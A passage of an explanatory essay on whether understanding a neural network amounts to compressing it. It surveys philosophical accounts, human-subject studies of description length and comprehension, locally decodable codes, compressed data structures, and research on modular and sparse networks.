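Kepler's laws are a different sort of example, because people can use them. They let Kepler predict a planet's position to within a small fraction of a degree, but he couldn't explain why the planets followed his laws, as Isaac Newton later did. Queloz and Beckmann treat this as a difference in depth. Newton's laws also cover moons, comets, tides and falling objects, so they give a shorter total description once the data include these. On this view, the deeper explanation is the one that compresses more, provided the data are broad enough.

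### The direction of causes

A flagpole and its shadow present another difficulty. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon,

length of shadow = height of pole ÷ tan θ.

Someone who knows the sun's angle can calculate the length of a pole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. Either way, they only need to write down one of the two lengths. But although the pole's height explains the shadow's length, the reverse isn't ordinarily true.

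Kitcher replied that people already need a pattern that explains the sizes of objects by how they were made or grew, because many objects cast no shadow. Adding a pattern that derives heights from shadows would lengthen the list of patterns without yielding more conclusions. A common objection is that this reply doesn't work for Newton's mechanics, whose equations work equally well for calculating forward or backward in time. Astronomers can calculate where the planets are today from where they will be next year, and this method covers as many cases as calculating forward, even though next year's positions don't explain today's.

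Wilkenfeld denies that understanding something always requires knowing its causes. Mathematical truths have no causes, but people understand them. He also argues that someone can understand the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand largely by knowing that it helped start the First World War. Wilkenfeld worked out from that effect that the archduke must have been important and that his killers were probably foreigners. But he grants that only causal information can answer "why did it happen?" if the question means "what caused it?"

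People who study how a network produces its answers are usually asking a causal question. In the rounded circuit from ARC's 432-parameter network, neurons 2 and 4 together hold the largest number so far, and neuron 7 holds the gap between that record and the newest number. So, in the worked example,

newest number + neuron 7 = neuron 2 + neuron 4.

Someone recording the activations could use this equation to leave out either neuron 2 or neuron 7, and the saving would be the same. The equation doesn't show what happens when an engineer deletes a neuron. Deleting neuron 4 makes neuron 2 lose the record, whereas deleting neuron 7 leaves neuron 2 unchanged. To predict these effects, a person needs to know which neurons feed into which others, and they can't work that out from the saving in the activation records.

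Morales Carbonell (2023), in *Compressing Graphs*, mentions a hypothesis on which compression might reveal causal direction. If X causes Y, describing X first and then Y given X may take fewer bits than the reverse. This can't hold in general for Kolmogorov complexity, because a standard theorem shows that both orders take nearly the same number of bits. Any sizeable difference must come from the more restricted codes that researchers use in practice. With a neural network, though, engineers can usually find the causal direction by changing a part and observing the result.

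### Compressible graphs

Morales Carbonell's main proposal is that what people grasp when they understand something has the structure of a graph, a set of points joined by lines. The points might stand for events, objects or claims, and the lines for causes or logical connections. People can compress these graphs by finding patterns in the connections.

His example has four points, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, with lines joining *a* to *b*, *b* to *c*, *a* to *c*, and *c* to *d*. A person could remember all four lines, or remember the rule that every point is joined to every other, with two exceptions, *a* to *d* and *b* to *d*. The second description is only a little shorter here, but with 100 points and the same two exceptions, the full list would contain 4,948 lines. The rule corresponds to the hypothesis in MDL, and the exceptions to the data given the hypothesis.

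This proposal allows for connections that a list of separate facts would leave out. Morales Carbonell cites an example from Georgi Gardiner in which two robots store the same facts, but only one also stores links between them. Gardiner argues that the robot with the links is in the better position. Links take up space, so the longer record could be the better basis for understanding.

Morales Carbonell doesn't claim that the most compressed graph is always best. A table with an entry for every pair of points usually takes up more space than a list of each point's neighbours, but it makes it faster to check whether two points are joined. He also distinguishes compression from summarization, which keeps only the features that matter for a task. Two people with different tasks may need different summaries of the same graph, and neither has to be the shortest.

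A neural network is a graph, with units as points and weights as the strengths of the lines. Engineers have the whole graph and can compress it, but they still don't understand how the network works. Morales Carbonell's proposal adds structure to the compression account, but it also requires a person to be able to process and manipulate the graph. He says that he isn't offering a complete theory of understanding.

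### Competence through predictive compression

Queloz and Beckmann reject the claim that understanding is compression, and call compression the "shadow" of understanding. In their view, to understand something is to have a mental model of how its parts are related. The model lets a person predict observations, which makes compression possible because observations that can be predicted don't need to be stored separately.

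One example is an hourly weather report that says either "rain" or "dry". Without a pattern, a day's report takes 24 symbols. If a forecaster knows that a cold front brings six hours of rain, they can send just the hour the rain starts and any exceptions. The knowledge that lets the forecaster shorten the message also helps them predict tomorrow's rain.

The emphasis on prediction helps with a problem that Wilkenfeld raises for his own account. Suppose 22 measurements follow a simple quadratic curve, with some random error in each. A much more complicated curve might pass closer to all of them, and storing it could then take less space than storing the quadratic and the exact errors. Wilkenfeld accepts that the complicated curve gives a better understanding of those 22 measurements alone. But he says the quadratic gives a better understanding of how they fit into the wider world, because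 it predicts new measurements more accurately.

Queloz and Beckmann make future data part of the goal from the start. They propose that people try to find a model M that minimizes

L(D_future | M) + λL(M).

The first term is small when the model predicts new data well, and the second is small when the model is simple. The number λ sets how much simplicity matters. A physicist looking for a universal law might set it high, while an ethnographer studying one culture might set it lower. Future data isn't available, so people have to use past data, and preferring simple models helps them avoid mistaking random errors for patterns.

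Queloz and Beckmann also explain why people value simple models so highly. A model has to fit in someone's memory and be easy to reason with. People also need to show others that they know what they are doing, and to teach what they know. For example, an astronomer can remember Kepler's three laws, apply them, cite them to a doubter and teach them.

A network trained only for accuracy doesn't have to persuade or teach anyone, so Queloz and Beckmann expect such training to produce what they call opaque understanding, which predicts well but is too complicated to communicate. ARC's two networks for finding the second-largest number fit this idea. The handmade one has more parameters, but its designers had to be able to follow it, and its main idea can be stated in one sentence. The smaller network was produced by training, which didn't require that anyone be able to follow it.

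Queloz and Beckmann offer these social pressures as a philosophical hypothesis and don't test it with experiments. Even if they are right, a preference for ideas that are easy to teach may not favor the shortest ones. Nicod's axiom is shorter than the ordinary rules of logic, but most students would find the ordinary rules easier to learn.

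## Whether shorter descriptions help people understand

Queloz and Beckmann's explanation of why people value simple models is a hypothesis about psychology. Other researchers have given people descriptions of different lengths and measured how well they learned from, used or found mistakes in those descriptions. Nearly all were small, such as a formula for apartment prices or a 15-line computer function.

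### Learning a category from examples

The best evidence that short descriptions help comes from experiments on learning categories. In 2000, the psychologist Jacob Feldman tested 41 kinds of category in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* and compared how hard each one was to learn with the length of its shortest logical formula.

He measured a formula's length by counting how many times features appear in its shortest equivalent. Features appear four times in "large and dark, or large and light", but it means the same as "large", so its length is one. "Large and dark, or small and light" has no shorter equivalent, so its length is four.

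This measure explained an old result. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied categories of objects with three features, each with two possible values. There are eight such objects, and each category contained four. There are only six types of category like this, if we ignore which particular features and values are used. The table describes the six types for objects that are large or small, dark or light, and round or square.

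| Type | Example | Length of shortest formula | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | All the small objects | 1 | Easiest |
| II | Large and dark, or small and light | 4 | Second easiest |
| III, IV and V | Three of the four small objects and one large one | 6 each | About equal |
| VI | Objects with none or exactly two of the properties large, dark and round | 10 | Hardest |

A formula that just listed the four members would have a length of 12, so the hardest category also compresses least.

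Feldman's own experiment had 215 participants and used pictures of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. A screen showed every member of a species in the top half and every non-member in the bottom half for 10 to 20 seconds. The participants then saw the amoebas one at a time and had to say whether each one belonged to the species.

Accuracy fell as the shortest formula got longer. But length and a second factor, whether the members were the smaller or the larger group, together explained only about half of the variation in accuracy. Swapping the labels "member" and "non-member" leaves the length of the formula unchanged, yet people did better when the members were the smaller group. Feldman thinks this is why people learn "large and dark" more easily than "large or dark". Both have a length of two, but the first covers one of the four combinations of size and shade,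 and the second covers three.

Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, found that description length also accounted well for how people learned categories that varied along two dimensions. Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called Feldman's result important but asked how far it would extend beyond logical categories.

Feldman's participants saw labelled examples and had to find the pattern themselves, without ever reading a formula. The experiment therefore shows that people find patterns with short formulas more easily, but not that they understand more when given a shorter text. The formula for Type VI, for example, is long only in a language restricted to "and", "or" and "not". In English, the rule is just "an even number of these properties". People struggled to find the rule, but someone who had been told it could probably sort all eight objects without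 much trouble.

### Predicting a model's output

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave people model descriptions to use. Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results.

One version of the model used two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight. Some participants saw the formula and others saw only the model's predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments, with all eight features listed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose the apartments so that both versions gave the same prediction for typical ones, to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the model was presented.

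In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then tried to guess the model's predictions for new ones. Those who saw the two-feature formula made the smallest errors. Those who saw the eight-feature formula had everything they needed to calculate the answer, but they made larger errors than anyone else, including people who saw no formula and had to rely on the practice examples. The eight-feature formula seems to have been too long to use comfortably.

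The short formula did not, however, help participants correct a bad prediction. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced much too high because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. Participants who could see a formula, whether short or long, stayed closer to the bad prediction than those who couldn't. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same results.

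Seeing the formula may have distracted people from the unusual apartments. In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and those with a formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out the unusual apartments, and for them the disadvantage of seeing a formula almost disappeared. A short description can therefore make a model easier to predict without helping people notice when it is wrong.

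Other studies also suggest that people do better with fewer items. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, describes work that counted the mental operations a person needs to follow a model, and reports that interpretability fell as this number rose. For image classifiers, *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which the largest group of participants preferred explanations with fewer than 16 concepts, and accuracy was highest with at most eight. The 2026 paper treats this as a target, and most of its explanations use eight concepts or fewer.

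### Lines, concepts and repetitions

A longer explanation usually has more lines, introduces more concepts and repeats more terms, so comparing long explanations with short ones can't show which of these features makes an explanation harder to understand. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied these three features separately in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*.

The researchers wrote sets of rules by hand, in the style of rules that machine learning systems produce. For example, a rule might be that if the weather is rainy and an alien is grumpy, the alien wants dairy or vegetables. Because the rules were about aliens, participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. A parallel set of experiments replaced the food with medicines and the circumstances with symptoms.

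Participants had three tasks: to predict a recommendation, to check whether a given recommendation fitted the rules, and to work out whether changing one fact about the alien would alter the answer. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and didn't take too long over any answer. The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly.

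| Change to the rules | Medicine version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's outcome | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more new concept | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |

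A new concept slowed readers about as much as five extra lines did. The effect of new concepts was statistically significant in both versions, while the effect of repetition was significant in neither. The effect of length was significant in only one version, but the paper's text and its table of results differ on which one. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems* (2018), an earlier report on this research, also found that new concepts slowed people more than repetition did, but in that report the number of lines mattered too.

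The last row is the most surprising. A concept here was a combination of conditions, such as "rainy and grumpy, or calm", that appeared in more than one rule. Programmers and mathematicians would normally name such a combination, which also makes the two-part code shorter when the combination recurs often enough. But participants were faster when they read the whole combination each time. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may have made the rules harder to scan.

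Each named concept appeared only twice after its definition, so readers had little chance to benefit from learning it. Someone who spent months with a set of rules might prefer the names. The 2018 report raises the question of whether defining new concepts becomes more worthwhile when a system has very many inputs, as most neural networks do.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues think complexity affected only the time taken because they had told participants to put accuracy before speed. With at most ten lines to read, people could make up for a harder explanation by spending another 20 seconds on it, but this might not work with ten thousand lines.

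Shortening an explanation can also remove information people need. Lage and colleagues cite a study of a recommendation system by Kulesza and others, in which more complete explanations helped people understand accurately how the system worked. They also cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

### Terse code and longer code

Programmers can often choose between shorter and longer code that does exactly the same thing. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) tested how often small patterns in C mislead people. They took 19 candidate patterns from winners of a contest for deliberately confusing programs. For each one, they wrote equivalent code without the pattern, then asked 73 participants to work out what both versions would print.

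Fifteen of the 19 patterns caused significantly more mistakes. Some were terse, but others were longer than their replacements. In the table, an effect of 0.1 is small and 0.6 is very large.

| Pattern | Equivalent without the pattern | Longer version | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `013` | `11` | Pattern | 0.60 |
| Define `M1` as `64 - 1`, then write `M1 * 2` | `64 - 1 * 2` | Pattern | 0.36 |
| `V1 = V2++` | `V1 = V2; V2 = V2 + 1` | Equivalent | 0.34 |
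| `if (4 % 2)` | `if ((4 % 2) != 0)` | Equivalent | 0.10 |
| Set `V1` to 5, then print `V1` | Print 5 | Pattern | 0.00 |

The first pattern misleads people because a number that starts with 0 in C is in base eight, so `013` means eleven. The second gives 64 − 2, or 62, because C pastes in the text of the definition before doing any arithmetic, but it looks as if it should give 63 × 2, or 126. In both cases, reading the symbols in the usual way gives the wrong result. The last pattern adds an unnecessary step, but readers know what it means and it caused no extra mistakes.

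Length therefore doesn't explain the results well. Code was confusing when readers had to know or remember an unusual rule, and terse code often depends on such rules. The third pattern, for example, combines two actions in one expression, and the reader has to remember which happens first.

In a second experiment, 43 people traced the output of four larger programs from the contest. All versions had tidied layouts and neutral names, but only some kept the confusing patterns. Gopstein and colleagues reported that people who read the versions without the patterns were five times as likely to get everything right and gave up a quarter as often. At least one of these clearer programs was slightly longer than the original. Because the programs came from a contest for confusing code, the result is poor evidence about terse code in general, but it does show that a shorter program can be harder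 to follow. In *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, Langhout and Aniche (2021) repeated the approach with 132 computer science students and found that seven of 14 patterns increased mistakes.

Names provide a cleaner test because changing them doesn't change the program's structure. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt asked 72 professional C# developers to find mistakes in short functions. The names in each function were full words such as `request`, abbreviations such as `rqs`, or single letters.

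The developers found an average of 0.78 mistakes a minute with full words, 0.65 with abbreviations and 0.66 with letters. Full words therefore made them about 19% faster, while abbreviations were no better than letters. Full words helped only when the developers had to understand what the code was meant to do, and the names made no significant difference when they only had to find a syntax error, such as a missing bracket.

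All the functions started with comments that explained the variables, so the developers who saw single letters had the same information as those who saw longer names. They just had to go back to the comments to look up what each letter stood for, and they spent more time reading them. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* reports a similar experiment, in which 88 Java developers located mistakes about 14% faster with longer, more descriptive names. Again, the longer names didn't help with syntax errors.

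Hofmeister and colleagues explain the advantage of words partly by chunking, the grouping of several items into one meaningful unit. People can keep only a few items in mind, perhaps three to five, but an item can be a single letter or a whole familiar word. Function inputs can be grouped too. A programmer who sees `drawCell(a, b, c, d, e, f)` has six unrelated items to remember. If the inputs are named `x, y, size, r, g, b`, the code is longer, but the programmer can group them into a point, a size and a colour and has only three items to remember.

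This also helps explain why new concepts were such a burden in the experiment with aliens. Developers already know a word like "request", but Lage and colleagues' participants had to learn every concept from its definition. Shortening a name may also do little harm if the name remains recognizable. Hofmeister and colleagues cite an experiment by Lawrie and others in which abbreviations such as `isPriNum`, for `isPrimeNumber`, worked nearly as well as full words.

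### Learning from what a machine has learned

A different test is whether a description makes the person who studies it better at a task. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, proposed this in 1988 as the highest of three standards for machine learning. A system meets the weak standard if its predictions improve with more data. It meets the strong standard if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols. It meets the "ultra-strong" standard if it also teaches people what it has learned, so that they perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

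Michie's standard sets no limit on length, so a long textbook could meet it. A ZIP file of a network's weights would fail. Comparing people who receive an explanation with people who only study the data also matters, because people often learn something from examples alone.

Stephen Muggleton, Ute Schmid and colleagues tested the standard in a 2018 paper on ultra-strong machine learning, using a system that learns logic programs (sets of if-then rules about how things are related). Participants couldn't work out a relation from the examples alone, but they could apply it correctly once they read the program's definition. In another experiment, comprehension depended on both the program's complexity and whether its invented concepts had meaningful names. Like the results for C#, this suggests that part of a description's value comes from what the reader already knows.

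Lisa Schut and colleagues ran a similar test on the large neural network in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched the network's activations for directions that might represent concepts unfamiliar to human players, and kept the ones another network could learn from. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's choices, and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

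This study is some of the most direct evidence that people can learn from the inside of a large network. But the grandmasters learned from examples of play and already knew a great deal about chess, so the study provides little evidence about whether shorter descriptions teach better. Four people are also too few to show how large the effect is. A player can also learn when to make a certain kind of move without learning how AlphaZero's weights find it.

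### From small rules to large networks

The other experiments used descriptions that a person could read in a few minutes. They show that length affects how quickly people can use such a description, but that familiar names and conventions can matter more than length. Extending these results to descriptions of large networks is an inference, and it may not hold, because a concept that isn't worth defining for ten lines of rules might be essential in a description of a million features.

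The tasks also differ from explaining a mechanism. Guessing a model's output tests prediction, which people can learn from examples. Lage and colleagues' counterfactual questions changed a fact about the alien but not the rules. Finding and correcting a mistake in a program is closer to explaining a mechanism, because the developer has to work out which part is responsible and what would happen if it changed.

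A model's type doesn't guarantee that people can understand it either. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, discusses a strict standard called simulatability, which requires that a person be able to work through every step of a model's calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network, even though people often treat linear models and decision trees as understandable and neural networks as opaque. For instance, a linear model with 10,000 inputs takes 10,000 multiplications, while ARC's 10-parameter network takes at most 16.

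Lipton also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree that asks ten yes-or-no questions about each case can contain 1,023 questions in total, so following one case through the tree is much easier than reading the whole tree.

Even being able to simulate a network isn't enough to understand it. ARC's 432-parameter network needs fewer than 3,000 multiplications to process a sequence, so a patient person could do the whole calculation by hand. They would see every intermediate number but still wouldn't know what most of the neurons do.

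## Locality and modularity

Gietelink Oldenziel answered the ZIP puzzle by saying that a useful description must let a person look up one part without unpacking the rest. In *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, he compares such descriptions to codes that let a reader recover one bit of a message from a few bits of the coded version. Codes that require reading only two bits are enormously long. He suggests that understanding may face a similar limit, so that a description can't be both very short and easy to consult.

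Locality here means that a reader can answer a question about one part of a network from a small part of the description. The proposal raises two separate issues: whether a description must be so much longer to be local, and whether a local description explains anything.

### Reading one bit of a coded message

A code turns a message *x* of *k* bits into a codeword C(*x*) of *n* bits. In *Exponential Lower Bound for 2-Query Locally Decodable Codes via a Quantum Argument*, Kerenidis and de Wolf call a code (*q*, δ, ε)-locally decodable if some randomized procedure, given any position *i*, reads at most *q* bits of the codeword and outputs the message bit *x*ᵢ with probability at least 1/2 + ε. The procedure must succeed for every message and every position, even if someone has changed up to a fraction δ of the codeword's bits.

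The Hadamard code does this with two queries. Its codeword has one bit for every subset of the message's positions, and the bit is 1 if the message has an odd number of 1s in those positions. A three-bit message has eight subsets, so the message 101 becomes an eight-bit codeword.

| Positions in the subset | none | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codeword bit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

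To find the second bit of the message, the decoder picks a random subset of positions and reads its codeword bit. It then reads the bit for the same subset with position 2 added, or removed if it was already there. Suppose it picks positions 1 and 3, and both codeword bits are 0. Because they agree, the second message bit is 0. If they had differed, it would have been 1.

There are four such pairs. If one codeword bit is wrong, it spoils only one of them, so the decoder is still right three times out of four. In general, it is right with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

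*Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* explains why the decoder has to spread its queries evenly over the codeword. Reading only the codeword bit for position 2, which is a copy of the second message bit, would save a query, but the decoder would be wrong every time if someone had changed that bit.

The drawback is length. A Hadamard codeword has 2ᵏ bits, so a message of 100 bits needs about 10³⁰. Kerenidis and de Wolf proved that no two-query code can avoid exponential growth. Their bound is

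*n* ≥ 2^(c*k* − 1), with c = 1 − H(1/2 + 3δε/14),

where H(*p*) is the entropy, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability *p*. The proof uses quantum computing. One quantum query can replace two ordinary ones, with a slightly higher error rate, and it can consult all *n* positions at once using a state of only about log₂ *n* quantum bits. Anyone holding that state could recover whichever message bit they chose. An earlier theorem says that such a state needs a number of quantum bits proportional to *k*, so log₂ *n* has to grow in proportion to *k*.

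If the codeword is undamaged, δ is zero. Then H(1/2) = 1, c = 0, and the bound only requires *n* to be at least one half. It has to be this weak because an undamaged message needs no code, and any of its bits can be read directly. The exponential length is therefore needed to protect against errors, and local reading without errors requires no extra length.

This undermines the analogy with interpretability. Unlike ZIP, which shortens a file, a locally decodable code lengthens a message so that it can survive damage. Researchers who study a network normally have a perfect copy of its weights, so they don't need that protection.

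### Three queries

A reply to Gietelink Oldenziel's post claims that even three-query locally decodable codes must grow exponentially, and links to a *Quanta* article from January 2024. The article appears to be about a theorem for a different type of code. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linear 3-Query Locally Correctable Codes* (Kothari and Manohar, 2023) proves exponential growth for codes that let the decoder recover any bit of the original codeword. Locally decodable codes only have to let it recover any bit of the message, which is easier.

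Kothari and Manohar point out that the theorem can't extend to decodable codes, because researchers have built three-query decodable codes of less than exponential length. The table shows what is known about codes for *k*-bit messages that tolerate a fixed fraction of errors.

| Type of code | Shortest known length | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Two queries, decodable | 2ᵏ | Exponential in *k* |
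| Three queries, decodable | Less than exponential, but more than any power of *k* | Roughly *k*³ |
| Three queries, correctable and linear | Exponential in √*k* | Exponential in *k*^(1/8) |

In *A k^(q/(q−2)) Lower Bound for Odd Query Locally Decodable Codes* (2024), Janzer and Manohar review and sharpen the work behind the roughly cubic minimum in the second row. They also report that Kothari and Manohar later extended the exponential bound for correctable codes to nonlinear ones. In *Near-Tight Bounds for 3-Query Locally Correctable Binary Linear Codes via Rainbow Cycles* (2024), Alrabiah and Guruswami raised the minimum in the last row, for binary linear codes, almost to the shortest known length.

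So the reply is wrong about decodable codes as far as anyone has proved, although the best ones are still very long. *Exponential Lower Bounds for 2-query Relaxed Locally Decodable Codes* (2026) confirms that no known decodable code with a fixed number of queries has a length that is a power of *k*. It also describes a relaxed type of code, in which the decoder may report damage instead of guessing. With a large enough fixed number of queries, these codes are only slightly longer than the message. A small change in what the decoder must do when there are errors can therefore greatly change the code's length.

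### Short files that allow quick access

The better comparison is with compressed data structures, which store data without loss in little space and still allow quick access to any part. The ten-letter message TATEATETEA shows how they can work. At two bits per letter, the message took 20 bits. Arithmetic coding reduced this to 16 but made every letter depend on the bits before it.

Suppose the sender splits the message into two blocks of five letters. With A as 0, E as 1 and T as 2, the first block is the base-three number 20210, or 183, and the second is 21210, or 210. Each block has 3⁵ = 243 possible values, so it fits into eight bits, which have 256. The whole message becomes 10110111 11010010.

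| Code | Length | Bits needed to read one letter | Message received if the first bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bits per letter | 20 bits | 2 | AATEATETEA |
| One arithmetic code | 16 bits | Up to 16 | ATATTEAATT |
| Two blocks of five letters | 16 bits | 8 | ATAAETETEA |

The blocks are as short as the arithmetic code, and the error leaves the last five letters intact. The lengths match partly by luck, because 243 is close to 256. For a million letters, blocks of five would take 1,600,000 bits, about 1% more than the theoretical minimum of 1,584,963.

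Larger blocks usually waste less space but take longer to unpack. Computer scientists used to expect that halving the waste would always mean doubling the reading time. Pǎtraşcu, in *Succincter*, showed that the waste can fall much faster. To store *n* letters from a three-letter alphabet, his method uses about

*n* log₂ 3 + *n*/(*w*/*t*)ᵗ

bits, plus a small header, where *w* is the number of bits a computer reads at a time and the reading time is proportional to *t*. If *w* is 64, and ignoring constant factors, *t* = 2 wastes one bit for every 1,024 letters, while *t* = 4 wastes one for every 65,536.

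The method avoids rounding each block up to a whole number of bits. Ten letters have 59,049 possible values, so storing them in 16 bits, which have 65,536 values, wastes 0.15 bits. The computer could instead divide the block's number by 256, store the remainder in eight bits and pass on the quotient, which is between 0 and 230. Since 256 × 231 = 59,136, this wastes only about 0.002 bits. The computer then groups the quotients from several blocks and encodes them the same way, repeating this for a few levels. To read one letter, it needs only that letter's block and the few groups above it.

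Real text also has patterns across several letters, such as a *u* after a *q*. *A simple storage scheme for strings achieving entropy bounds* (Ferragina and Venturini, 2007) describes a scheme that uses such patterns to store a string in close to the space needed by a code that predicts each symbol from a fixed number of earlier ones. A computer can retrieve a single symbol from the stored string in constant time.

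Another reply to Gietelink Oldenziel says that Lempel-Ziv compression, the family that ZIP belongs to, is fairly straightforward to modify to allow local decoding. Dutta, Levi and colleagues (2013) did this for LZ78, one member of the family, in *A simple online competitive adaptation of Lempel-Ziv compression*. A standard LZ78 file is a list of phrases, each made of an earlier phrase plus one new symbol, so the decoder may have to follow a long chain of references to read one symbol. Dutta and colleagues proved that for some strings, the decoder would have to read a large part of the file to recover a single symbol.

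Their solution adds shortcuts to a small, random share of the phrases. Each of these phrases also records its position in the original text and points to a phrase much further back in the chain. With very high probability, the file grows by at most a chosen fraction, such as 5%. The expected time to find a symbol grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, though choosing a smaller fraction makes the search slower.

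ZIP uses LZ77, a relative of LZ78 for which the best known methods for quick access are less compact. Whether quick access is possible in space proportional to an LZ77 file is an open problem, according to *Random Access to LZ-End* (2026). Very repetitive data are the hardest case. *Random Access in Grammar-Compressed Strings* (2026) reports that, for most ways of compressing such data, the best possible reading time is typically about log *n* / log log *n* steps. For a trillion symbols, that is about eight steps, again ignoring constants.

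There is therefore a trade-off between compactness and local reading, but it is usually mild. DFloat11 shrinks the file of a 405-billion-parameter model by about a third, and a computer can still retrieve any weight from a block of about two kilobytes.

### Parts of the file and parts of the mechanism

Locality alone does not make a description explanatory. An uncompressed weight file is fully local, because any weight in it can be read directly, but looking up the four-thousandth weight and finding a number such as 0.0237 does not explain the network.

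Someone replying to the post asks why the parts that matter should be those of the original file. They accept that understanding may involve dividing a whole into parts, but they say many explanations have parts in some more abstract space. The rotation matrix from the same discussion is a simple example. Its file has four parts, one for each entry, but the useful description has only one, the angle, and a reader can understand the matrix from that without looking up individual entries.

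The trained 432-parameter network that Keane studied shows the same thing. The spiral and the smaller shift he found are parts of the mechanism, but neither is located in one neuron or a small group of neurons. A code that gave quick access to each weight would not help anyone find them.

Another reply to the objection suggests that understanding requires "compositional compression", in which the parts connect through interfaces, so a person can reason about one part without decompressing the others. As the system grows, each part should also stay about as simple as before. On this view, locality is useful when it applies to questions about function, such as which part of a network closes a quotation and what would happen without that part.

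A description can be local in this sense only if the network is somewhat modular, meaning that it divides into parts that interact weakly. If every part strongly affects every other, an accurate description of what deleting one part does has to mention all the rest. The parts can be neurons, but researchers also look for separate features in the activations or separate components in the weights.

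### Nearly independent parts

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, called a system nearly decomposable in a 1962 essay on the architecture of complexity if the interactions within its parts are strong and those between them are weak but not negligible. Each part then behaves almost independently in the short run. In the long run, the other parts affect it, but mostly through their overall behavior rather than the details.

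Simon's example is a building whose rooms have thick walls and contain cubicles with thin partitions. Heat spreads quickly between the cubicles in a room and slowly between rooms. To predict a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes, a person can ignore the other rooms. Over a day, they need the other rooms' average temperatures, but not the temperature of each cubicle.

If any switch in a system of 20 on/off switches can affect any other, a person may have to consider every combination to study the system completely. If the switches form four groups of five, a person can study each group separately, along with any signals it receives from the others.

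| Arrangement | Combinations to study |
|---|---|
| All 20 switches interact | 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 |
| Four groups with no connections between them | 4 × 2⁵ = 128 |
| Four groups, each receiving one on-off signal | 4 × 2⁶ = 256 |
| Four groups, each receiving five on-off signals | 4 × 2¹⁰ = 4,096 |

Each extra signal doubles the work, so the groups need narrow interfaces as well as clear boundaries. Someone would also have to study how the groups' signals affect one another, which is easy with four signals and much harder with 20.

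ARC's analysis of the 432-parameter network benefited from this kind of structure. Each of the 16 neurons can be on or off, so there are up to 65,536 patterns at each step. Neurons 2 and 4 are almost independent of the others, so ARC could work out how they track the largest number by considering at most four patterns. It couldn't find similar groups among most of the other neurons.

### Looking for modules in trained networks

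Frankle and Bau found that pruning didn't make units easier to label, but they didn't examine how the surviving connections were arranged. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) examined this by treating each network as a graph of neurons joined by weights and using an algorithm to divide the graph into four groups.

They scored each division by its normalized cut, which is the share of each group's connection strength that leads out of the group, added up over all the groups. Four groups with no connections between them would score 0. Four equal groups with evenly spread connections would score about 3, because three-quarters of each group's connections would lead to other groups.

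A low score could result from the sizes of the weights alone, so the researchers compared each trained network with 320 copies in which they had shuffled the weights within every layer. The pruned networks often divided more cleanly than all 320 shuffled copies. But five of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, divided less cleanly than all their shuffled copies. The researchers also cautioned that the trained networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

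*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021) extended the tests to larger image classifiers and found that trained networks were typically more clusterable than networks with random starting weights. It also found that, in simple layered networks, rewarding clusters during training or building them into the starting weights produced cleaner divisions with little loss of accuracy. The paper presents easier interpretation as a hope, and a clean division alone doesn't show that any cluster has a job a person could recognise.

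*Seeing is Believing* (2023), by Ziming Liu, Eric Gan and Max Tegmark, introduced brain-inspired modular training, which gives each neuron a position in space and penalizes long connections. Training then tends to keep neurons that work together close to one another, and on simple tasks a person can see the resulting modules in a drawing of the network.

### Training with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied a stricter version of this idea to language models. They trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero by keeping only the largest weights in each matrix after each training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could take input from only a few places and send output to only a few.

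They tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a piece of text. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performed well. A circuit consists of nodes, such as individual neurons, and edges, the nonzero weights that connect them. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted text equally well.

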